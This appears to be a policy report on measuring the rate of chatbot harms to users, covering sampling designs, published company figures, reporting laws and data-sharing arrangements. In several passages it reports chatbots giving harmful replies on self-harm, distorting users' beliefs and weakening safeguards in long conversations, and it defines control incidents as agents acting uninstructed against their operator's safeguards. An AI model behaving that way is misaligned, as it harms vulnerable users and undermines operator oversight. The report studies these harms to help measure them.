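N is the number of conversations in the group, n is the number reviewed, and p is the share of those that were cases. The standard error of the total is the square root of 84,420, or about 291. The 95% interval runs from about 1,330 to 2,470 cases, or 0.13% to 0.25% of the million conversations. Those conversations are themselves a sample of the company's traffic, but that first stage of sampling adds almost nothing to the error.

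The unflagged group contributes 21% of the estimated cases but 94% of the variance. Each of the two cases found there stands for 199 conversations, so one more or one fewer would change the estimated total by about a tenth. At least two people should check every case in this group, because mistaking one short story for a real case would add 199 to the estimate.

With only two cases, the symmetrical interval is a rough approximation. A method suited to small counts gives an interval of about 0.15% to 0.29%, so the true rate could be further above the estimate than below it.

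A company that reviewed only flagged conversations would report 1,500 cases, with an interval from about 1,360 to 1,640. This looks more precise, but the interval excludes the total of 1,898 because the classifier in the example catches only about 79% of cases. If an update raised that to 95%, the reported count would rise to about 1,800, creating a false trend without any change in what users experienced.

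Reading more unflagged conversations improves precision the most. Reading another 4,000 of them would narrow the interval by 24%, compared with 3% for reading the remaining 4,000 flagged ones. Reviewers could also concentrate on conversations that scored just below the classifier's cutoff, where missed cases are more likely, but they would still need a large sample of the lowest-scoring conversations. If they read 2,000 of 950,000 such conversations and found no cases, the upper limit under the rule of three would still be 1,425 cases among the 950,000.

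### What OpenAI has measured

The best-known company figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which the company published on October 27, 2025. OpenAI estimated what share of the users active in a given week, and what share of messages, showed signs of three kinds of distress:

| Sign | Weekly users | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
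| Suicide risk | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two suicide figures use different definitions, so dividing one by the other would not show how many such messages each user sends. Adding up the rows would count some users more than once, because they show more than one sign.

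By September 2026 ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the suicide figure was still 0.15%, that would be more than 1.5 million people a week. The yearly number is much less certain. Over a year, 0.15% of a stable group of users would be affected if the same people showed these signs every week, and 7.8% (52 × 0.15%) if different people did each week.

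OpenAI gave no sample size, confidence interval or error rates for these estimates. It acknowledged that its system has to tolerate some false alarms to detect a useful share of real cases, but did not say whether it had corrected the 0.15% figure for false alarms. If the figure is the share of users flagged, and 30% of those users were real cases, as in the invented example, the true share would be 0.045% plus the share the system missed.

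More importantly, these figures describe users who may be at risk, whether or not ChatGPT made them worse, and leave out the rate of harmful replies. OpenAI estimated that its new safeguards had cut the rate of replies that fell short of its standards on self-harm by 65%, but did not publish the rate before or after. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. Mengesha and colleagues had the same difficulty because OpenAI gave some results only as relative changes or in graphs. They also found that Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026.

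On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would publish a Community Safety Report on violence prevention and other safety issues every six months. The first edition, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. It will include "relevant data" and anonymized examples, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI has not committed to any particular measure.

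The only number in the announcement was OpenAI's count of more than 200 referrals to law enforcement over possible violence between July and September 2026. Rijo notes that OpenAI did not say how many users or conversations were behind the referrals, or how many referrals it made in any earlier quarter. A rise in the next quarter could mean more threats, more reviewers or a lower threshold for referral. The referrals also reveal little about suicide, because OpenAI said in 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy.

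Other company totals have the same limitation. For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation made to a US clearinghouse. A count of alerts to parents would be even less informative if the alerts did not work, and *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of such a failure.

### Ordinary traffic and hard test conversations

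Companies publish far more about how their models perform in tests than about what happens in ordinary use. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 gave acceptable replies in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77%. OpenAI chose conversations that were especially likely to produce bad replies and warned that the error rates don't represent average traffic, so the remaining 9% is not the share of suicidal users who get a bad reply.

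Such tests are still useful for finding faults. OpenAI can include situations that a random sample would rarely contain, and it needs only a few hundred conversations to see whether a new model handles them better. For its GPT-Live voice models, OpenAI wrote artificial prompts, partly to cover "hard-to-sample" situations, and turned them into speech. But a model that does better in the tests may not do better in ordinary use.

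OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) is unusual in reporting both. Before releasing the two models, OpenAI gave them to some users as an experiment and measured bad replies in live conversations. It compared each model with its GPT-5 predecessor:

| New model | Topic | Acceptable replies in hard tests | Early result in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Mental health | Fell from 94.4% to 88.3% | Slightly better, low confidence |
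| GPT-5.1 Instant | Emotional reliance | Fell from 98.6% to 94.5% | Worse, low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Mental health | Rose from 46.6% to 68.4% | Slightly better, low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Emotional reliance | Fell from 81.2% to 78.5% | Better, high confidence |

In two of the four comparisons, the tests and the live traffic show opposite changes. The hard tests typically use very long conversations in which an earlier model has already behaved badly. A new model could handle these worse and still do better in the shorter, milder conversations that make up most of the traffic. OpenAI had high confidence in the live result for emotional reliance on GPT-5.1 Thinking, and anyone who relied on the test scores in that case would have been wrong about whether the model had improved or worsened.

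Confidence in the other rows is low because bad replies are so rare. If 0.01% of conversations contain one and a new model halves that share, an experiment needs about 470,000 conversations with each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes the classifier makes no mistakes.

Outside tests have the same limits as the company's own. In a study published in August 2026, the nonprofit research lab Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic made the simulations more realistic by supplying anonymized information about how real users talk to ChatGPT and Claude. Transluce found that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis but sometimes struggle with role-play and creative writing about suicide. Measuring how many people this affects would require counting how often real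 users role-play suicide.

### Anthropic's privacy-preserving studies

Anthropic has tried to measure what its users' conversations contain without having people read them. Its system, Clio, uses a language model to summarize each conversation, leaving out personal details. Clio then groups similar summaries and shows analysts only groups above a minimum size.

Anthropic used Clio to analyze about 4.5 million conversations from its free and Pro plans for *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025). It identified 131,484 (2.9%) in which people sought emotional support, personal advice or company. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations.

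The 2.9% is compatible with Pew's finding that 10% of American adults use chatbots for emotional support, even ignoring the difference in products. Someone who asks for support once a month and for help with code every day counts fully toward Pew's 10% but adds very little to Anthropic's 2.9%.

Anthropic also found that Claude pushed back against the user in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations. That could mean that most requests were harmless or that Claude agreed too readily. Sharma and colleagues came closer to measuring harm in a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, which also used automated analysis to protect privacy. They found severe potential to distort a user's beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. This figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 0.15%, which is a share of users over a week and is based on what they wrote, not on how the chatbot affected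 their beliefs.

Sharma and colleagues looked for change over time in conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Potentially harmful influence became more common in these conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. This is weaker evidence than the main estimate, because users choose which conversations to rate. Users also tended to rate the potentially harmful conversations more favorably, so if satisfied users became more likely to give ratings, the share of rated conversations that were potentially harmful would rise even if Claude had not changed.

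Barring people from reading conversations protects users' privacy, but it makes two-phase sampling harder because reviewers who see only summaries can't tell whether a summary missed a veiled reference to suicide. A company could let a few trained reviewers read a small random sample with names removed, or ask randomly chosen users for permission. Asking permission protects privacy better, but some users may refuse, a problem that also weakens data donation.

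### Counting users or conversations

A company that publishes only the percentage of conversations that are dangerous can miss a rise in the number of users affected. Suppose 990 users have 10 conversations each in a month and 10 heavy users have 300 each, for a total of 12,900. If every heavy user has 30 dangerous conversations and nobody else has any, 2.3% of conversations are dangerous and 1% of users are affected. If total use stays the same the next month but the dangerous conversations are spread across 100 users, with three each, 2.3% of conversations are still dangerous, but 10% of users are affected.

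Measuring harm per conversation and per user requires different samples. A random sample of conversations overrepresents heavy users, as does a survey shown inside an app. To estimate the share of users affected, it is simpler to sample users and classify everything they wrote during the month. The sampling error then depends mainly on the number of users, just as it depends mainly on the number of hospitals in NEISS.

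Mengesha and colleagues had to make assumptions to convert OpenAI's weekly share of users into a yearly number of conversations. They acknowledge that their figure may be too low, because one user may have several relevant conversations, or too high, because they may have counted a conversation lasting more than a week several times.

Sampling users rather than single conversations also suits harms that build up slowly. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a request may look innocent unless it is read together with subtle signs of danger in an earlier conversation. A classifier that reads each conversation separately would miss such a case. OpenAI now has a model write short, temporary notes about serious risks so that ChatGPT can take them into account in later conversations. Such notes could also help a classifier, but they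 contain errors, scoring 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's tests.

Long conversations are expensive to classify, even when the harm occurs within a single conversation. The 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study averaged about 82 messages per conversation and 250 conversations each. To save money, a company might classify only the last few messages or skip conversations above a certain length. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI has acknowledged its safeguards can weaken during longer interactions, so either shortcut would probably bias the estimate downward. A better way to save money is to put long conversations in a separate stratum, sample it more heavily and correct for the oversampling with weights.

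### Changes that break a series

When a company releases a new model, the rate of bad replies may change, and a good series of measurements should show that change. The series is misleading if the method of measurement changes at the same time. OpenAI warned in October 2025 that its future figures might not be directly comparable with its first ones, because its definitions and tools were still developing. It made the same point about test scores in its August 2026 update for GPT-5.6, listing policies, graders and datasets among the things that change.

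A company can adjust for such a break, as CPSC did when its sample of hospitals changed, by running the old and new classifiers on the same random sample of conversations and comparing the results. If the old classifier estimates the share of cases at 0.15% and the new one at 0.20%, the company can multiply earlier figures by 1.33. This assumes that the old classifier underestimated the share by the same proportion in earlier years, which becomes more doubtful the further back the series goes. Keeping an old sample of conversations to reclassify would be more reliable, but it conflicts with promises to delete users' data.

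Product changes can also alter the units being counted. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation when a user keeps fixating on violence. If a user then starts three short conversations instead of having one long one, the number of violent conversations rises from one to three, while the number of users stays the same. The logs also have to record which model wrote each reply, because OpenAI sends some sensitive conversations to a safer model, which may not be the one the user selected.

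### Conversations outside the frame

Users can delete conversations or choose a temporary mode, and OpenAI's usual practice has been to erase both kinds within about 30 days. People with more to hide may be more likely to use these options. If users delete 10% of conversations, and 1% of those are dangerous compared with 0.2% of the rest, then 0.28% of all conversations are dangerous. A company that sampled only the surviving conversations at the end of the year would report 0.2%. It could avoid most of this error by classifying a random sample every day and keeping only the totals, although some users would object to any analysis of a chat they had marked as temporary.

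Consumer chatbot logs omit many conversations with AI. Other companies build companion apps on models they rent from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and their conversations are not included in the figures for ChatGPT or Claude. Some business customers have contracts under which the supplier keeps no text. Small companion companies may keep logs but have no staff to analyze them.

Anyone with a suitable computer can also download an open-weight model, one whose developer has released its files to the public, and run it at home, where no company logs the conversations. This gap is likely to be worst for fraud and illegal sexual content, because people who want to avoid detection have good reason to use such a model. A survey could estimate how many people run models at home, but those who use them for fraud are unlikely to answer truthfully.

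These gaps can make a safeguard look more effective than it is. Suppose 1,000 users a month have dangerous conversations on a large service. New restrictions stop 200 of them and drive another 300 to an app with fewer safeguards, where they continue those conversations. The large service's count falls by half, but the total number of people having dangerous conversations falls by a fifth.

Public collections of chats can't fill the gaps. For WildChat (2024), Zhao and colleagues collected about a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to publication. LMSYS-Chat-1M (2023), by Zheng and colleagues, contains another million from a website where visitors tried and compared 25 models. Both sets of users found the website themselves, so nobody knows what chance an ordinary ChatGPT user had of being included. Someone in despair is less likely to confide in a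 chatbot after agreeing to publication, and people testing models may type shocking messages just to see the reply, so the number of suicidal messages could be too low or too high. Most of the replies also come from models that companies have since replaced. Researchers can still use the collections to draft a coding manual or practice with a classifier, but they would have to measure the classifier's error rates again on a random sample of the traffic they want to describe.

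## Getting data from AI companies

Public chat collections can't replace company logs, so measuring the rate of harm from ChatGPT or Character.AI requires either the company's cooperation or a law that compels it. For now, companies decide what to measure, how to define it and whether to publish the result. Several laws require them to report certain events, but almost none would provide both the number of cases and the amount of use for the same period.

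### Why companies hold data back

Companies can reasonably refuse to share conversations because users never agreed to let strangers read them. In November 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give lawyers for The New York Times and other publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, for a copyright case. OpenAI objected that almost all of the conversations had nothing to do with the case, but a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Removing names offers limited protection, because a man who mentions his job at the only bakery in a small town, his divorce and his daughter's illness is still easy to identify.

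Researchers can reply that they need much less than the lawyers received. To estimate a rate, someone has to read a few thousand sampled conversations, but the company's own staff can do this and release only the totals.

Some privacy critics object to the monitoring itself, whoever does it. In one article, Reclaim the Net, a website that campaigns against online surveillance, questioned the privacy cost of A5607, a New Jersey bill on chatbot companies' liability. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) quotes that article in *New Jersey Wants “Accountable” Chatbots, But At What Privacy Cost?* But EPIC supports the bill because it believes major chatbot companies won't voluntarily put safety ahead of profit.

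California's SB 1119, signed on September 10, 2026, shows why critics worry. The law will require companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Companies must therefore identify which users are minors, screen their conversations and have a way to contact their parents. A teenager with a violent father may have good reason to fear such an alert.

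Measuring a rate doesn't require any of this, because the company can remove identities before anyone reads the sample. Critics can answer that police, parents or courts may later want to use a classifier built for statistics. A law could forbid such uses, but it couldn't stop users from changing their behavior. If a tenth of suicidal users stopped confiding in a chatbot because outsiders study the logs, the recorded number of suicidal users would fall by a tenth, though no one would be safer.

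In the US, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that carry or store the public's messages from disclosing the contents without consent. It is unclear whether the Act applies to chatbots, because Congress had in mind email and similar services, where the company passes a message to someone else. When a person writes to a chatbot, the company's own system is the recipient. If the Act does apply, a company could give records other than contents, such as each user's hours of use, to a university more easily than to a government agency. Sharing only totals for all users would avoid most of these legal problems.

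US health privacy law covers hospitals, doctors, insurers and their contractors, so it usually doesn't apply to a chatbot company. It would apply to a hospital that wanted to match its self-harm patients to their chat histories. European data protection law gives special protection to health information, no matter who holds it, and that would include a message about suicidal thoughts.

Companies also regard detailed usage figures as trade secrets, because a rival could learn from them which features keep teenagers online. Regulators can publish combined figures for the whole industry, but these don't show which product is the most dangerous. They also give a dominant company little protection, because if it accounts for 80% of use, the combined figure is close to its own. Regulators could instead publish each company's harm rate after a delay and keep its minutes of use and revenue confidential,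 which would protect most of what a rival could exploit.

Fear of lawsuits may be harder to overcome. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that a candid report shows what failed and when the company knew, which could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as an engineer. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026 for allegedly misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. The threat of such lawsuits may also discourage companies from measuring harms, because without measurements they have no damaging figures to hand over.

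A 2002 US law known as CIPSEA offers a partial solution. It lets a statistical agency promise to use a company's answers only for statistics, which keeps them out of lawsuits and enforcement, and agency staff who disclose them can go to prison. But if a company's answers revealed a dangerous product, the regulator would have to build its case from other evidence.

TechNet, a technology trade group, objected to an early version of California's companion-chatbot law, arguing that annual reports and outside audits would be expensive for general-purpose models without reducing risk much, according to an analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025). A statistical sample would cost a large company little. If two people each spent five minutes on every conversation in a sample of 6,000, the work would take 1,000 hours, and four such samples a year would occupy about two full-time employees.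 That could be too much for a companion app with a staff of five. Business surveys handle this by including every large company and a random sample of small ones.

If a company soon deletes conversations and keeps only the totals, an auditor who arrives three months later has no conversations to check the totals against. The company could instead encrypt a small random sample of conversations, give an outside body the key and destroy the sample after the audit. It would have to tell users about this before they start a temporary chat.

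A company that controls publication can mislead readers with accurate figures. Suppose it tracks ten harms, and six fall during the year while four rise. If it publishes only the six that fell, readers will think the product has become safer in every respect. Official statistics offices prevent this by announcing in advance what they will publish and when, and regulators could require AI companies to do the same.

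### What current laws would provide

Most AI reporting laws concern severe single events. The table shows what each rule would offer someone estimating a harm rate for chatbots, as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | What companies must provide | Use for a harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Reports of serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | Cases only |
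| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Duties for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Their own monitoring after release, and reports of serious incidents | Cases only |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Applies to ChatGPT from January 2027 | Data that approved researchers request to study systemic risks | Possibly both cases and exposure |
| California SB 53 | In force | Reports of catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | Almost none |
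| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Almost none |
| California SB 243 | Reporting starts July 2027 | Yearly number of crisis referrals | A count without exposure |
| FTC orders of 2025 | One-time study | Monthly use by age group, and some data on harmful content | Good exposure data, few cases |
| US federal incident plans | Partly voluntary, partly still in design | Reports of breaches, hacks and loss of control | Almost none |

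Mengesha and colleagues point out that under the EU AI Act, Article 55 incident reports go to the EU's AI Office and Article 73 reports go to national authorities, and none of these bodies has to combine or publish them. The Act's definition of a serious incident also excludes many harms that most people would consider serious. Article 72 and a related code of practice require companies to collect data on how their systems perform after release, but neither specifies how to analyze the data, so two companies could comply and still produce figures that can't be compared.

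The two state laws on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, are narrower still. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so a hundred suicides after a hundred separate conversations would not qualify. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and that reports will be unreliable until there are standards for describing incidents. They also want reporting to cover everyone who builds or deploys a product, since the developer of an open-weight model can't see what others do with it. This broader coverage would matter for companion apps, because many of them run on other companies' models.

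The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is the only one of these laws written specifically for companion chatbots. It requires companies to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and the office must publish the data. Companies don't have to report their number of users or conversations. The bill doesn't specify whether the referral count should cover only Californians or everyone who uses the service.

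The count could even make an app with poor detection look safer. Suppose users express suicidal thoughts in 1,000 conversations on each of two apps. One detects 900 and refers those users to a crisis line, while the other detects 100. The published figures would be 900 and 100, and a parent comparing them might choose the app that missed nine cases in ten. SB 243 requires companies to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts but doesn't require them to report the measurements.

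The July 2025 version would have been more useful because companies would have reported how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. California's public health department had said it could collect and publish the data with its existing staff. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, blamed industry pressure for weakening the law, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*.

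SB 1119 also lost provisions that would have helped outside researchers. An earlier draft, described in the California Legislature's *SB 1119*, would have given qualified researchers anonymized, combined data from the law's child-safety audits and created a public channel for complaints. Another draft, described in a separate analysis of the bill, the California Legislature's *SB 1119*, would have let them read the confidential audit reports if they agreed to protect the contents. The official digest of the enacted law, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), mentions neither proposal. It describes independent audits that the attorney general can obtain "for cause" and must then keep confidential.

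The best example of a statistical request comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies that offer companion chatbots to answer questions within 45 days, and an official at each company had to swear to the answers. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) covers every month since January 2022. For each product and age group, companies must report daily and monthly active users, chat sessions per user and minutes of use. They must also report how common sexual content is in the chatbots' replies, by age group. PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures* adds that companies must give monthly complaint counts by topic and age.

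These answers would provide most of the exposure data that estimates of chatbot harm now lack. For sessions and minutes, however, the FTC asked for the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles but mistakenly left out the average and the total. Suppose two services each have 1,000 users and the same three percentiles, and differ only in that the heaviest 50 users average 60 hours a month on one and 200 on the other. The FTC would receive identical answers, although people spent 7,000 more hours a month on the second service. The percentiles would miss this difference among the heaviest users, who may be most at risk of dependence.

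Each company also decides what counts as a chat session, but must explain its definition. Studies like this usually end in a staff report, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025), and the FTC can publish confidential business figures only in combined or anonymous form. A single study also can't show a continuing trend.

Curi reports that in October 2026 the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, to look for violations of consumer protection law. These documents could reveal that a company hid a problem, but they are unlikely to show how common the problem was.

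The White House's new AI task force announced in October that developers must report incidents immediately, and it assigned a Defense Department official to design the process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Hoefer explains that the guidance defines a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's safeguards. A chatbot confirming a user's delusion in an ordinary conversation would probably not qualify. Hoefer reasonably expects a body of reports to reveal recurring failures, which would help identify hazards, but the reports won't include the number of conversations in which nothing went wrong.

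### Whether European researchers can study ChatGPT

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers a right to data from very large platforms and search engines. On August 31, 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to fall under the Act's strictest rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It will have to assess risks including harm to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being.

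The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, which leaves it unclear whether researchers can get data on conversations that don't use search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no web search. A teenager who tells ChatGPT about wanting to die may never trigger one. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that chat could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, and that the design of the underlying model affects search as well. The Commission has not settled whether chat is covered, and researchers may not find out until a data request is refused and the dispute goes to court.

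Article 40 offers two kinds of access. Article 40(12) lets researchers, including those at nonprofits, get data already public on a service's interface, which is useful for studying posts on X but not much help with private chats. Article 40(4) lets researchers approved by a national regulator request internal data to study systemic risks or judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate. A company can ask the regulator to change the request if it doesn't have the data, or if disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative.

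An Article 40(4) request could produce an actual rate of harm for ChatGPT in Europe if chat is covered. Researchers could ask for the number of monthly users, a random sample of conversations coded under their own case definition, and the classifier's error rates. But access lasts only as long as the project, so a permanent series would require repeated successful applications.

### Lessons from social media

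Researchers have tried for years to get data from social media companies, and their limited success should temper expectations of AI companies. In 2018 Facebook faced a scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained data on as many as 87 million users from an academic's personality quiz. Soon afterwards, the political scientist Gary King and the law professor Nathaniel Persily founded Social Science One to give academics safer access. Facebook would provide the data, and independent academics would choose the projects without needing the company's approval.

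Facebook took almost two years to release the main dataset, which came out in February 2020. It showed how many people had viewed, shared and clicked on some 38 million web links, with random noise added to protect individuals. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that the figures didn't match a Facebook report on its most viewed content. Facebook then admitted that the dataset's US figures left out about half of its American users, those who had not engaged enough with political pages for it to infer their politics.

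That error could easily have changed a study's conclusion. If both halves viewed the same number of links, and unreliable news made up 6% of the included half's views and 2% of the omitted half's, a researcher would have reported 6% when the true share was 4%. Independent academics had chosen the projects, but none of them could check the data against Facebook's own records. Giglietto found the error only because Facebook had published a second set of figures, produced in a different way.

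A data series on harm could end abruptly if it relies on a tool that a company provides voluntarily. In August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let journalists and researchers see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Academics and nonprofit researchers could apply to use its replacement, but most newsrooms could not.

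A legal right to data has helped, but slowly. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give a nonprofit group public data about the German election, but X contested the order, and the dispute outlasted the election. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. Two months later it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Researchers gained a legal route to internal data only in October 2025. By September 2026, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the research group AlgorithmWatch was using its approved access to study whether Google's AI summaries reduce visits to news sites.

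### Six ways to share data

Companies and outsiders could share data in several ways, each with its own weak point:

| Arrangement | Who reads conversations | What outsiders can check | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed statistical return | Company staff | The arithmetic, and whether figures fit surveys and earlier returns | Interpret the case definition narrowly |
| Outside sampling code | Company staff | Whether the company drew the sample at random | Keep some conversations off the list |
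| Secure research room | Approved researchers | Coding decisions and error rates | Supply incomplete data or delay access |
| Trusted intermediary | The intermediary's staff, or only its software | Overlap between services, and later hospital treatment | Choose or fund a friendly intermediary |
| Totals with added noise | Company staff | Large changes | Add more noise than privacy requires |
| Legal protection for reporters | Whoever investigates the report | Errors that employees know about | Label damaging records as protected |

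A fixed statistical return is a form that every company completes in the same way each quarter. It would give the number of users, conversations and total hours by age group and model version. It would also show how many conversations the company sampled, flagged and reviewed, and how many cases reviewers found among the flagged and unflagged ones. An outside analyst could then recalculate the estimate and its margin of error instead of accepting a single percentage.

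Surveys offer a rough check on the exposure figures. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 44% of American adults used ChatGPT, or roughly 117 million people. If OpenAI reported only 20 million American adult users that month, something would be wrong. A report of 90 million would be harder to dispute, because some people use the service less than once a month. Surveys can't check the number of dangerous replies nearly as well, so relying on a return alone means trusting the company a great deal.

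Outside control of the sampling code reduces the need to trust the company. Each day, the company would list the identification numbers of all its conversations and publish a digital fingerprint of the list, a short code that changes if anyone alters an entry. An outside body would then publish a random number, which the sampling code would use to pick conversations. The company couldn't choose a flattering sample because it wouldn't know the number in advance, and it couldn't edit the list later without changing the fingerprint.

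A dishonest company could still leave dangerous conversations off the list before it made the fingerprint. To catch this, inspectors could hold test conversations from ordinary-looking accounts and check whether all of them appear. If the company omits a share q of such conversations, the chance that at least one of n tests is missing is:

**chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ**

With 100 test conversations, inspectors would have a 99% chance of catching a company that omits 5% of conversations, and a 63% chance if it omits 1%. The same tests could measure how many known cases the classifier misses. The tests work only if the company can't recognize the test accounts. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test conditions. Inspectors would also need to prevent a staged crisis from diverting safety staff or sending the police to someone's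 door.

In a secure research room, approved researchers read conversations on a controlled computer and can take out only results that someone has checked for private details. They can recode a sample, dispute the company's case definition and find harms that its classifier was not built to detect. This access intrudes more on users' privacy because strangers read real conversations. Researchers would also need to check totals against the original logs, because this access would not have exposed Facebook's error if the room had contained the same incomplete dataset.

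A trusted intermediary could answer questions that no company can answer alone. If OpenAI, Character.AI and several hospitals each replaced names with codes generated from the same secret key, the intermediary could avoid double-counting people who use both services. It could also find out how many users who received a dangerous reply later went to an emergency department.

But such an intermediary would hold highly sensitive records that hackers, police and litigants would have reason to want. Hospitals and lawmakers objected when CPSC's contractor for NEISS-R sought identifiable patient records, and would probably object more strongly to adding people's chats. Matias and Zhang call for strong rules on conflicts of interest in incident reporting, and the intermediary would need them too. If companies paid its costs directly, they could threaten to leave when they disliked its findings, so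 funding it through a government levy would be safer.

Adding noise lets a company publish detailed tables without revealing whether any one person is in them. The usual standard is *differential privacy*. For any possible published result, it requires that:

**probability with a person's data ≤ e^ε × probability without it**

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. At ε = 0.5, one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.65.

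A common method adds random noise with a scale equal to the most that one person can change the count, divided by ε. If the company counts affected users, one person changes the count by at most 1, so with ε = 0.5 the scale is 2 and the noise stays within about 6 in 95% of cases. Noise of that size hardly matters for a national count of 1,900 users, but it can exceed a count of four teenagers in one small state.

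If the company counts conversations instead, a heavy user with 300 dangerous conversations can change the total by 300. The noise could then be as large as 1,800, almost as large as a count of 1,900. The company could count at most ten conversations per user, which would reduce the noise to about 60 but hide much of what happens to the heaviest users.

The protection also weakens as the company publishes more. After 12 monthly releases at ε = 0.5, the guarantee is only as strong as for one release at ε = 6, and the limit has risen from a factor of 1.65 to about 400. A regulator would therefore have to decide early which tables are worth publishing. It should also let auditors see the exact figures, because noise makes mistakes like Facebook's harder for outsiders to notice.

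Legal protection would encourage people to admit failures that no sample would reveal. Since 1976, US pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally doesn't use the reports to punish them unless they involve an accident or a crime. An AI company's employee might report that a new classifier had stopped detecting Spanish messages in March, which would explain a sudden fall in the measured harm rate.

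If the law keeps companies' reports out of court, a company could abuse that protection by sending embarrassing documents to the reporting system and then claiming that courts can't see them. A law could prevent this by protecting only the report itself and leaving the original logs, emails and test results open to investigators. The law would also need to protect employees from dismissal, since a company that publishes false figures has good reason to silence employees who know they are false.

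## Turning several sources into rates, trends and alerts

A harm rate is the number of cases divided by a measure of exposure. For chatbots, these two numbers will often come from different sources. For example, hospitals can supply the number of cases and a survey can supply the number of users, though a company can supply both for its own product. The rate makes sense only if both numbers describe the same people over the same period.

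### Choosing a denominator

Suppose that recorded cases of a harm rise from 1,000 to 1,500 in a year, while people use chatbots more often but for shorter conversations:

| Exposure | Year 1 | Year 2 | Cases per million, year 1 | Cases per million, year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 12 million | 100 | 125 | +25% |
| Conversations | 500 million | 1,000 million | 2 | 1.5 | −25% |
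| Hours | 100 million | 150 million | 10 | 10 | None |

The same data can show a rising, falling or flat rate of harm, depending on the denominator. Dividing cases of dependence by hours of use can hide the harm, because long hours are also a symptom of dependence. Analysts should choose the main denominator before they see the results, and publish the rates calculated with the other denominators alongside the main one.

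CDC's *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems* (German, Lee and colleagues) require the cases and the denominator to match on characteristics such as age and period. Suppose a hospital sample implies 20,000 emergency visits a year for self-harm involving a chatbot. Dividing by the roughly 135 million American adults who use chatbots gives about 15 visits per 100,000 users. If 4,000 of those visits were by teenagers, they should be left out because the denominator counts only adults, and the correct adult rate would be about 12 per 100,000.

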